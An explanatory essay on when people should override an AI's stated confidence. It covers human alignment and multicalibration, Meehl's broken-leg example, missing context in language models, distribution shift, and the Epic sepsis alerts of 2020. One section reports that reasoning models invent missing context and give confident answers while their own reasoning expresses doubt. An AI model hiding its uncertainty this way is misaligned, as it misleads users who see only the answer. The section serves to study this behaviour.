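Both parties are calibrated. The AI's 40%, for instance, is the average of 20%, 20% and 80%. But in the middle column, the chance that treatment will help *falls* from 80% to 20% as the doctor's confidence rises from 50% to 60%. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the best policy there is to treat at 50% but not at 60%, which leads to the right decision 80% of the time. A doctor with a monotone policy who treats at 50% must also treat at 60%, and she can be right at most 70% of the time. Either party alone would be right 60% of the time, so the AI's help still improves her accuracy, but by 10 percentage points instead of the possible 20.

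Improving the model without giving it new inputs would not necessarily solve this problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that it can arise even if the AI's confidence equals the true probability given all its inputs. The doctor can be more confident about some patients than others even when the AI's inputs for them are identical, and calibration doesn't constrain how outcomes vary with the doctor's confidence among those patients.

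### Human alignment

Human alignment rules this problem out. An AI's confidence is aligned with a person's if the true probability of an outcome never falls when both parties' confidence in that outcome rises or stays the same. The middle column of the table above violates this condition. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that under perfect alignment, some monotone policy is always the best possible.

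They also show that small violations of alignment do limited damage. Suppose a right decision scores one point and a wrong one scores zero. If an AI is aligned to within a tolerance α, some monotone policy comes within 2.5α of the best score. With a tolerance of two percentage points, that policy's accuracy would be at most five percentage points below the best.

Human alignment does not make the confidence-gap rule safe, as a small change to the 45-patient example shows. Suppose both parties give 0.9 to 35 patients, all of them healthy. The AI gives 0.9 and the doctor 0.2 to five other patients, one of whom is healthy. The AI gives 0.2 and the doctor 0.9 to the last five, one of whom is also healthy. Both parties are still perfectly calibrated, and the AI is now perfectly aligned with the doctor. The confidence-gap rule is right about 37 patients, while each party alone is right about 40.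 The best policy is to answer "healthy" only when both parties give 0.9, which is right about 43 patients. This policy is monotone, so a sensible doctor could arrive at it, but not by comparing her confidence with the AI's.

### How multicalibration secures alignment

Multicalibration means calibration within many subgroups at once. Researchers developed it to make predictions fairer to different groups of people, but it can also help find where people add information to a prediction. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use levels of the person's confidence as the subgroups. If the AI is calibrated within each level, a prediction of 60% means a true probability of 60% whether the doctor is doubtful or sure. A higher prediction then always means a higher true probability, so alignment follows.

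One way to achieve this starts with past cases where the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the outcome are known. A developer groups these cases by the person's confidence, splits each group into equal-sized bins by the AI's confidence, and calculates how often the outcome occurred in each bin. For a new case, the share from the matching bin replaces the AI's original confidence.

The adjusted number already combines both judgments, because it depends on the person's confidence as well as the AI's. In the original 45-patient example, the AI's 0.9 would become 1 for patients to whom the doctor gives 0.9, and 0 for patients to whom she gives 0.2. With perfect multicalibration, the doctor should act on the adjusted number unless she knows something that her stated confidence does not capture. Comparing it with her own confidence could undo the benefit of the adjustment. In the modified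 example, the AI's 0.2 would stay at 0.2 when the doctor gives 0.9, because one in five of those patients is healthy. A doctor who followed the confidence-gap rule would still override the AI for those patients and be wrong four times out of five.

This method has practical drawbacks. The person has to state her confidence before the AI produces its number, but in many systems the AI goes first. Using more levels of confidence also requires more data, and rare combinations are hard to estimate. For example, the one patient to whom both the person and the AI gave 0.2 would be a poor basis for adjusting the AI's number.

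### Evidence from four tasks

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of this effect in 15,063 predictions that other researchers had collected from 471 participants in the US. The participants dated paintings, detected sarcasm, recognised US cities in photographs or judged from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave their confidence before and after seeing an AI's confidence, and all had been told that the AI was 80% accurate.

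Each score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case, so 50% is chance. The largest alignment violation is the biggest drop in the observed frequency of "yes" when neither the human's nor the AI's confidence falls.

| Task | Largest alignment violation | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1.3 points | 84.4% | 79.0% | 84.7% |
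| Art | 5.8 points | 86.7% | 72.7% | 82.0% |
| Sarcasm | 22.4 points | 89.9% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Census | 29.8 points | 80.0% | 77.3% | 79.9% |

People with the AI's help did better than people alone on every task, but they beat the AI only on the cities task, where alignment was best. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez regard this as support for their theory, but the support is weak because the margin was only 0.3 percentage points and the other three tasks don't fit the pattern. On the census task, alignment was worst, yet people with the AI's help nearly matched the AI. They fell furthest behind it on the art task, where alignment was second best. The tasks also differed in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call for caution until an experiment varies alignment within a single task.

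The data more clearly support the assumption that people use monotone policies. Participants moved further towards an answer the more confident the AI was in it, whatever their own initial confidence. They did this even on tasks where higher AI confidence did not always mean a higher true probability.

The "AI" in these tasks was also unusual because its confidence was a noisy average of human annotators' confidence (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*). The results may not carry over to a model that makes different kinds of errors from people.

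### The card-game experiment

Two years later, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran the experiment they had called for and reported it in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*. The 703 participants played 24 rounds of a card game. In each round, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card picked at random from the pile was red or black. The participant stated how confident they were that it was red, then saw the AI's confidence and could revise the guess. Each correct final guess won a point, each wrong one lost a point, and every point at the end was worth £0.12.

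The design made the AI perfectly calibrated. For each confidence level the AI reported, there were two equally common kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the AI's figure implied and one with fewer by the same amount. Participants could use their cards as a clue to which kind of pile they faced, and the experimenters varied how good that clue was.

The experiment had four groups of about 100 people each. In the first, the game favoured black cards when the pile had more red cards than the AI's figure implied, and red cards when it had fewer. The participants' confidence therefore tended to mislead them about exactly the information the AI lacked. In the second group, the game did the opposite, and in the third it drew the cards without bias. The fourth group saw cards biased as in the first, but the experimenters had adjusted the AI's confidence by multicalibration, using data from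 302 other participants.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured alignment and calibration in each group.

| Group | Largest alignment violation | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading cards | 20 points | 3.6 points |
| Misleading cards, adjusted AI | 12 points | 3.3 points |
| Unbiased cards | 6 points | 5.5 points |
| Cards that exaggerate the difference | 10 points | 9.0 points |

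The misleading-cards group had the worst alignment of any group, but its unadjusted AI had a smaller calibration error there than in the two other groups that used it. A developer who checked only calibration would have preferred the AI in the misleading-cards group.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez counted a final guess as right if it was the more common colour in the pile. Participants whose first guess was wrong switched to the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the misleading-cards group. Those whose first guess was right ended up with the right colour one or two points less often in the better-aligned groups.

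This comparison probably overstates the effect of alignment, because the experimenters changed the participants' evidence as well as the alignment. In the better-aligned groups, the AI disagreed more often with participants' first guesses, so it had more chances to correct bad ones. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also calculated the best accuracy that any monotone policy could have reached in each group, and it hardly differed across groups. The limit in their earlier theorem therefore can't explain most of the gap in performance.

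The multicalibrated AI provides a cleaner test because its numbers were changed but the misleading cards were kept. It raised the share of right final guesses by about two percentage points, whether the first guess had been right or wrong. The evidence was strong only when the first guess had been right. When it had been wrong, the odds that the adjustment helped at all were about 2.6 to 1. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger benefit from finer bins or more data but did not test this.

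### Alignment and learning from experience

Participants in the card game had only 24 rounds to learn when to trust the AI. Corvelo Benz and colleagues study how alignment affects such learning over a longer run. If a person has four levels of confidence and the AI has ten, then without alignment she may have to learn the right decision separately for each of the 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, she needs to learn only one threshold for each level of her own confidence. For example, when she is very doubtful that a treatment will help, the AI's confidence may have to exceed 90% before she should treat, while 30% might be enough when she is nearly sure.

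Corvelo Benz and colleagues measure a learner's regret, its total loss compared with using the best policy from the start. With *h* levels of human confidence, *b* levels of AI confidence and *T* decisions, any learner's regret can grow at least in proportion to √(*hbT*). Under perfect alignment, they give a method whose regret grows no faster than √(*hT* log *T*), a bound that doesn't depend on the number of AI confidence levels.

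They then simulated learners on the data from the four tasks and the card game. Although none of these datasets was perfectly aligned, learners that assumed one threshold per level of human confidence found the best policy with less regret than a learner that treated every combination separately. The only exception was the census task, where the threshold assumption was wrong because the frequency of the outcome did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence, even among people who were equally confident.

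These learners were algorithms with perfect records of past cases, and people may learn more slowly. The algorithms also saw the outcome of every case, whatever they decided. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave open how much alignment would help a learner in that position.

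## What can a person know that the model never saw?

The doctor's reason for overriding the AI is a sign missing from the patient's record. The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who spent much of his career comparing clinicians' judgments with statistical formulas. In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), he imagines a formula that gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Meehl thought it obvious that the prediction should change. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the several hundred cases used to build it.

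A 90% chance that the professor goes to the cinema means odds of 9 to 1, so a new fact reverses the prediction only if its likelihood ratio in favour of staying at home is above 9. A broken leg's ratio is well above 9. But if the observer knows only that the professor looked tired, and tiredness has a ratio of 2, the probability that he goes is still 82%.

An observer can be less confident than the formula and still be right to override it. Suppose a neighbour is only 80% sure that it was the professor who broke his leg. If it was, the professor has perhaps a 2% chance of going, and if it wasn't, the formula's 90% stands, so his overall chance of going is about 20%. The neighbour should therefore override the formula, even though he is only about 80% confident that the professor will stay at home, compared with the formula's 90% for his going.

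In a 1996 article with William Grove, Meehl explained why a broken leg is such good evidence. Anyone who checks can establish the break with near certainty. Common experience with a huge number of people shows that a broken leg keeps them from getting about. It does so whatever their age, profession or taste in films, so nobody has to work out how it interacts with the formula's other inputs. The inference also needs no disputed theory. A therapist's hunch about a patient's hidden motives would usually meet none of these conditions.

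Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that people too often think they have found an exception to a formula. In the few studies they reviewed where clinicians could see a formula's conclusion and override it, the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had always followed the formula, because their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones. Dawes and colleagues thought that clinicians who overrode more sparingly might do better than the formula, but nobody had tested this properly.

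### Why the model lacks the evidence

Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish the data a machine brings to a shared task, such as sensor readings and database records, from what a person brings, such as tacit context, intentions and local constraints. In their hypothetical example, an algorithm uses health data to predict what resources an emergency patient will need, while the staff know that the patient doesn't speak the language and will need more. A hospital could close this gap by adding a language field to its records, but other gaps are harder to close.

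Sometimes nobody records the evidence. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) studied 3,369 children whose illness did not seem severe when a doctor examined them. Six of them later went to hospital with a serious infection. A doctor's feeling that something was wrong despite the examination had a likelihood ratio of 25.5, about twice that of the sign in the doctor's case. The feeling was associated with cues such as a child being drowsy or not laughing, which a medical record may have no field for. However, serious infection was so rare that the feeling raised its probability only from about 0.2% to about 4%. Of the 46 children who prompted the feeling, two had a serious infection. A doctor with this feeling has good reason to watch the child more closely, but not to conclude that the child is seriously ill.

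Other evidence is recorded, but in a form the model can't process. The AI in the study by Agarwal and colleagues took only X-ray images as input, so it could not use the clinical histories that improved the radiologists' diagnoses. A model that also accepted text might have used them.

Some facts did not exist when developers collected a model's training data. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on questions whose correct answers had changed since their training data ended. Someone who follows the news may know the new answer, while a model needs some way to look it up. Models that did better on the questions they could answer tended to be worse at declining the ones whose answers had changed.

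Finally, some evidence is available only to someone who knows the patient well. Of the circumstances Van den Bruel and colleagues examined, a parent's concern that this illness was different from the child's earlier ones was the most strongly associated with the doctors' gut feeling. A doctor meeting the child for the first time could learn this only from the parent. Similarly, only the patient can say what her aims are and which risks she would rather run.

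### When the model predicts the wrong thing

An AI can have all the relevant evidence and still answer a different question from the one the person has to decide. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future health-care costs, and the hospitals treated high predicted cost as a sign of high need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of patients receiving extra help who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

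The cost predictions could be accurate. The program could have been perfectly calibrated and 99% sure that a patient would be cheap to treat, without giving a doctor good reason to think the patient was healthy. Her confidence about the patient's health was therefore not comparable with the program's confidence about cost.

The outcome a model learns from can also depend on the treatment past patients received. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was true in the data because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A doctor deciding whether to send such a patient home needs to know the risk *without* intensive care, and the model's confidence is not evidence about that risk.

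Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that accurate predictions often fail to improve people's lives, partly because the measured outcome is only a stand-in for the real goal. They cite an observational study which found that a Wisconsin system for identifying students at risk of dropping out had weak or no effects on student success. A school can correctly predict that a student will drop out without knowing whether its help would keep her there.

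Recognising a wrong target is easier than correcting for it. A doctor who departs from a cost-based score has to estimate need more accurately than cost predicts it. Obermeyer and colleagues found that doctors with a say in who received extra care undid only a small part of the program's bias.

### Language models with missing context

A language model works from what the user types and whatever it can retrieve with tools such as web search. If the user leaves out a necessary fact, the model can ask for it, decline to answer or make an assumption. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. Nobody can answer without the dog's weight.

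Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. They made some of these by taking problems from mathematics and science tests and deleting everything before the final question. They counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with necessary patient details left out, the models almost never abstained when they should have. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones in the same family.

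Models trained to reason through problems at length did worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of these models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less often on average and often invented the missing context. In many cases, the written reasoning expressed doubt but the final answer did not, so a user who saw only the answer would miss the doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain.

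When Kirichenko and colleagues gave models instructions describing the situations in which they should not answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, without many more needless abstentions. Another language model scored the responses and agreed with human judgments 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

A model that answers instead of abstaining could still report low confidence. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked five models for an answer and a confidence figure on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one experiment, they added increasingly strong warnings that the clinical information might be incomplete. The models mostly kept their answers. GPT-5 was right on 82% to 84% of the questions whatever the warning, and its average confidence was slightly lower than its accuracy. The experiment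 did not remove any clinical details from the questions, however, so a model that kept its answer had not overlooked anything.

In another experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models differed widely in how often they chose this new option, and some kept choosing wrong answers with high confidence. This tests whether a model notices that no remaining option is right, but it doesn't show how much a model's confidence would fall if a decisive symptom were missing.

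van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, did remove the evidence. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, questions about 400 paragraphs and cut the paragraphs short by varying amounts. The model answered each question ten times at every length, and van Buuren measured its confidence as the share of the ten answers that agreed, not by asking for a percentage.

He then looked at 148 questions for which the paragraph made a large difference. With the full paragraph, all ten of the model's answers were the same and correct. With no paragraph, the answers became less consistent, but confidence fell only to 52%, while accuracy fell to 5%.

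Even this understates the problem in one respect, since van Buuren chose the 148 questions partly because the model's answers varied without the paragraph. On another 41 of the 400, the model consistently gave the same wrong answer without it. One question asked what "AFC" stood for in a paragraph about American football. With the paragraph, the model answered "American Football Conference". Without it, the model answered "Asian Football Confederation" with a measured confidence of 100%, so asking repeatedly would not have revealed that the question was ambiguous.

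The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a user who knows she left out a relevant fact has reason to discount the model's confidence, whether or not the model detects the omission.

### Supplying the missing fact

A user can often give a language model the missing fact and ask again. If the new answer reflects the fact correctly, she no longer needs to override the model. She should treat the new answer as already including her evidence, for the reasons given earlier about information overlap.

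The evidence that models respond to added facts is mixed. In van Buuren's experiment, giving the model the full paragraph removed about 80% of the variation in its answers across all 400 questions. That is close to the best case, because the paragraph contained the answer and the model only had to find it.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested language models that judge whether requests to an AI, or its responses, are safe. Adding information that explained each request consistently improved the judgments on one set of requests and made no significant difference on another. Irrelevant information left the performance of most models almost unchanged.

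In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026), people and language models rated how creative products were from short descriptions, some of which included an extra sentence about the product's context. The extra sentence changed people's ratings but had little effect on the models'. One possible explanation is that the sentence changed the standard for judging the product rather than stating an answer, and a model can read such a sentence without applying it.

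A user can run a small version of these experiments. She can ask the same question in separate conversations, with and without the fact, and compare the answers. If she knows the fact matters a great deal but the answer barely changes, she has good reason to rely on her own judgment. She can also add a fact that shouldn't matter. If that changes the answer as much as her fact did, the earlier change is weak evidence that the model used her fact properly.

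### How much is context worth?

A model with fixed inputs can't account for a fact those inputs leave out, such as a broken leg. Iakovlev and Liang (2024) ask in *The Value of Context* how much a patient should value a human evaluator who can learn such facts in conversation.

In Iakovlev and Liang's model, a patient has many yes-or-no characteristics that together determine how severe a condition is. The human and the algorithm both see the standard ones, such as symptoms and test results. The algorithm also sees a fixed set of others, which might include genetic or financial data. The human sees fewer of these additional characteristics, but can learn different ones about each patient through conversation. Iakovlev and Liang favour the human by assuming that the conversation always reveals whichever characteristics would benefit the patient most. Both evaluators interpret what they see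 correctly, and each estimates severity by averaging over all the combinations of characteristics that fit what they see.

The value of context is how much better the patient does with this ideal conversation than with an evaluator who sees only the standard characteristics. It can be large when one characteristic changes the meaning of another. Dizziness, for example, may mean something different in a patient who is fasting. In an extreme case, severity is *c* if two characteristics match and −*c* if they differ. An evaluator who sees only one of them has to estimate zero, while one who sees both knows the severity exactly.

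Iakovlev and Liang assume that a patient doesn't know in advance which nonstandard characteristics matter, or in which direction, and that adding characteristics doesn't make the condition more predictable overall. Their main theorem is that, under these assumptions, the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the number of characteristics grows.

For example, suppose there are 20 nonstandard characteristics, and severity varies independently from one profile to another. A human who learns two of them still has 2¹⁸, or 262,144, profiles that fit the patient, and the average severity over so many profiles is almost the same as the average over all of them. Even the most favourable of the 211 ways to reveal up to two characteristics would typically move the estimate by less than 1% of the standard deviation of severity. An algorithm that sees 18 of the 20 has only four profiles left, and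 its expected squared error is a quarter lower than if it had seen none.

A patient who wants the most accurate evaluation should choose the algorithm once there are enough characteristics. Iakovlev and Liang find that 14 are enough if the human sees 10% of them and the algorithm sees 90%, given a mild condition on the patient's preferences. But someone who dislikes variation in the evaluation itself, such as a risk-averse worker whose wage equals the evaluation, would prefer the human, because an evaluator with less information gives less variable evaluations.

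The theorem does not apply to facts whose effects the patient already knows. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of someone who lived near Chernobyl during the nuclear disaster and is now being evaluated for thyroid disease. A broken leg is another such fact. Once the evaluator has taken all such facts into account, the remaining context is worth little on average. The theorem can also fail if so few characteristics matter that the patient can mention all of them. A job candidate might be able to do this in an interview if only ten characteristics affected his performance. A conversation can't convey the patterns an algorithm finds in a scan if nobody can describe them. That could change if researchers learned to describe the patterns in terms of a few features.

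Iakovlev and Liang leave out evidence that only the human can obtain, and they compare a human working alone with an algorithm working alone. A doctor considering an override has already seen the AI's prediction and may need to add only one fact. In the example with 20 characteristics, adding one of the two that the algorithm lacks would leave two profiles instead of four and reduce its squared error by another third. To benefit, the doctor would have to know how the new fact combines with the other 18. This would be difficult with most facts, but a broken leg keeps the professor at home whatever his other characteristics are.

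## What happens to the AI's confidence when conditions change?

A broken leg changes the forecast for one professor, but a new disease or scanner can change the right forecast for every patient a model assesses. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers used to build an AI and the cases it now assesses. The AI's stated confidence may stay at 95% while its accuracy falls. A person who knows that conditions have changed then has reason to discount the 95%, even if she has learned nothing new about the case in front of her.

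### Why the confidence doesn't fall by itself

Suppose a model estimates the probability of a bacterial infection from body temperature alone. Its developers adjust it until its probabilities match the recorded outcomes of past patients as closely as possible. The resulting model gives even odds at 38°C, and the odds triple with each extra degree. At 40°C the odds are 9 to 1, so the model is 90% confident. At 42°C they are 81 to 1, or almost 99%, even if no past patient was that hot. In that case, a model that gave 50% at 42°C but was otherwise identical would have fitted the records equally well, because the fitting penalises only errors on past patients.

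Large neural networks have the same weakness, though they use many more inputs. A classifier with ten labels also spreads all its confidence over those ten, even when none of them applies. The usual remedy for overconfidence, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities. Developers choose that number using past cases held back from training, so the method works only while new cases resemble the old ones.

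### Three kinds of change

Sometimes only the inputs change, not what they mean. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an urban hospital that takes over rural practices and starts seeing different patients. Doctors can notice this change and report it. They are less likely to notice a software update that redefines one of the model's variables, unless the model's predictions start to look odd.

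The base rate can also change. If ill and healthy patients each look as they did before, and only their proportions differ, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a simple correction, which shifts the log-odds of every prediction by the same amount. If the base rate of illness rose from 20% to 35%, the odds of illness would rise by a factor of about 2.15 for every patient, and the AI's 10% would become 19%. One doctor would be slow to notice the rise, because she would expect seven of 20 patients to be ill instead of four, and chance can easily produce that difference.

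The hardest change to correct is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. If a new virus starts causing most fevers of 40°C, the temperature model still gives a 90% probability of bacterial infection, and each patient's record looks ordinary. A doctor may know about the virus from the news or from colleagues, but other changes of this kind attract less attention. For example, Finlayson and colleagues mention that differences in what hospitals are paid for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, led to more recorded diagnoses.

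### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well models stay calibrated under such changes. They trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test set (16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths). To measure calibration error, they grouped predictions by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps.

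The table gives their results for small pictures in ten categories. A quarter of the distorted sets had errors at or below the first figure, and a quarter had errors at or above the last.

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted network | 5.7 points | 12.7 points | 28.8 points |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 points | 4.9 points | 18.0 points |
| Average of ten networks | 3.1 points | 3.7 points | 11.0 points |

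Accuracy and calibration both worsened as distortion increased, whatever the method. Temperature scaling worked well for slight distortions but much less well for strong ones. In a separate test on predicting ad clicks, it made calibration under shift worse than leaving the model unadjusted. Averaging several networks trained from different random starts performed best under shift on most tasks, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit.

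Ovadia and colleagues tested some models on inputs that belonged to none of the categories in their training data. Most models trained on handwritten digits still gave confident answers when shown other kinds of images. The researchers also trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from genetic sequences, then added sequences from 60 other classes to the test. Even with the best method, answers given with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

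### Calibration in newer models

More recent image models have done better. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) confirmed that older networks become worse calibrated under shift, but found that current ones had lower calibration error on shifted images than on familiar ones. The current models had been underconfident on familiar images, so some loss of accuracy would bring their accuracy closer to their confidence. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models trained on more data tend to be more accurate and better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs.

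The results for language models are mixed. *CALIBER* (2026) describes training models on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. The training also improved calibration on two sets of questions from other fields, but noticeable errors remained. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports tests of reasoning models in languages other than those used to calibrate them. The calibration error was 14 points for the models' word probabilities and 8 points for a new method. A variant of that method did well on familiar data but did worse than the word probabilities when the mathematics problems changed.

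If new conditions only make an AI's confidence too high or too low, outcomes from those conditions can help correct it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites an experiment in which as few as 50 labelled examples recovered most of the lost calibration. But the change can also remove the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports this for biomedical questions after an extreme shift in difficulty. Given one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence only about half the time, no better than chance. Rescaling such confidence figures cannot make them useful for deciding which answers to trust.

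The passage of time after training can have a smaller effect. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and tested it on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 admissions, about 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it did in the original period.

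### The Epic sepsis model in April 2020

Conditions changed much more abruptly for the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that many US hospitals use. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, describes the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital set the program to raise an alert at a score of 6.

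Three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, it paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were far too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that oversaw the hospital's clinical AI, attribute the problem to distribution shift. The model had learned from patients whose fevers often pointed to bacterial sepsis, but now many patients had fevers from a new virus.

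Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' impression against records from four health systems. They compared the week three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases with the week three weeks after. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and was 23% two weeks later.

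The nurses were right about the number of alerts, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more likely to need an alert. A high rate of false alarms would not prove miscalibration, because even with a perfectly calibrated model, 94 of every 100 alerts at a score of 6 would be false. Comparing scores with outcomes before and after the change would have been a better test of calibration.

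The model also had problems before the pandemic. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) reports that University of Michigan researchers found it missed many undiagnosed cases while raising alerts for one in five hospitalised patients. Its performance also varies between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals that looked for the reasons.

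Still, the hospital had a good case for the pause. Even correct alerts take up staff time, and hospitals had designed their responses around bacterial sepsis. The nurses had evidence about the alerts as a whole, which a comparison of confidence on one patient would have left out. They did not have to be more than 94% sure that any particular patient was free of sepsis.

### Discounting the AI's confidence

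A person who suspects shift can allow for it with a short calculation. Suppose an AI reports 95% on a yes-or-no question. If conditions are unchanged, it is right 95% of the time at that level of confidence, and under shift it is right 60% of the time. The person thinks there is a 40% chance that conditions have shifted. The AI's effective confidence is then

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%.

The odds that the AI is right fall from 19 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1. Before the drop, justifying an override took independent evidence for the person's answer with a likelihood ratio above 19. Now a ratio of 5 is enough, and it gives that answer a probability of 54%.

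| Chance of shift | AI's effective confidence | Likelihood ratio needed to override |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 19 |
| 10% | 91.5% | 10.8 |
| 20% | 88% | 7.3 |
| 40% | 81% | 4.3 |
| 100% | 60% | 1.5 |

The last row shows that shift alone doesn't justify an override. Even if the person is certain that conditions have shifted, the AI's answer is still more likely to be right until she has some evidence against it. With a likelihood ratio of 5, she should override if the chance of shift is above one in three. With the bedside sign from the earlier example, which had a ratio of 12, a chance of about 8% would be enough.

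She should also settle on her 40% estimate for the chance of shift before she considers her evidence about the case. Suppose she sees a sign that appears in 50% of cases where the AI is wrong and 10% of cases where it is right. Because the AI is wrong more often under shift, the sign raises the chance of shift from 40% to 59%. If she then restarts the calculation from 59%, she counts the sign twice and gives her answer a probability of 63% instead of 54%.

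The calculation assumes that her evidence is just as informative under shift. This assumption matters because 84% of the AI's expected errors come from shifted conditions. If the sign became less common among the AI's errors there but stayed just as common among its right answers, its likelihood ratio under shift would have to stay above about 4.1 to justify the override. At a ratio of 2, her answer would have only a 37% chance of being right.

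### How well people cope with shift

People's evidence often gets weaker when conditions change. In Undark's *Amid a Pandemic, a Health Care Algorithm Shows Promise and Peril*, the physicians Vishal Khetpal and Nishant Shah recall facing COVID-19 in spring 2020 with "outdated clinical intuitions". A doctor who had learned what a fever usually means was relying on past patients too.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, measured how much accuracy people and AI each lose when cases differ from the AI's training data. Online workers predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release or reoffend, and guessed people's professions from short biographies. Each worker saw ten cases like those in the training data and ten unlike them. One way to create this difference for defendants is to train the AI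 on older people and test it on younger ones. The table shows the percentage of right answers when the workers had no help.

| Task | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, shifted cases | AI, shifted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

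The AI lost accuracy on all three tasks when conditions changed. People lost about five points on each of the two tasks about defendants and gained about five on the task about professions. The change closed most of the AI's lead on the defendant tasks, but people did not clearly overtake it on either. With the AI's help, people occasionally beat it by small margins on defendant cases under the new conditions.

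Liu and colleagues' results don't support the idea that people reliably sense when a shift has made an AI less accurate. On the tasks about defendants, the workers agreed with the AI less often on shifted cases, including when it was wrong, which might mean that they noticed the shift. But on the biographies, where they should have had the best intuitions, they agreed with it *more* often on shifted cases, although it had become less accurate.

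In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people who rarely learn whether a model was right judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. This works as long as their confident answers are right. A doctor whose intuitions were out of date could use the same test and end up distrusting a model that was correct.

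### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Software can also check for shift by measuring how far a new input is from the training data. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) found that such detectors could tell familiar health datasets from unfamiliar ones with high accuracy for image, sound and motion data. In an online study, people trusted a prediction less when it came with a low score from this kind of detector. A warning may therefore help people adjust to shift.

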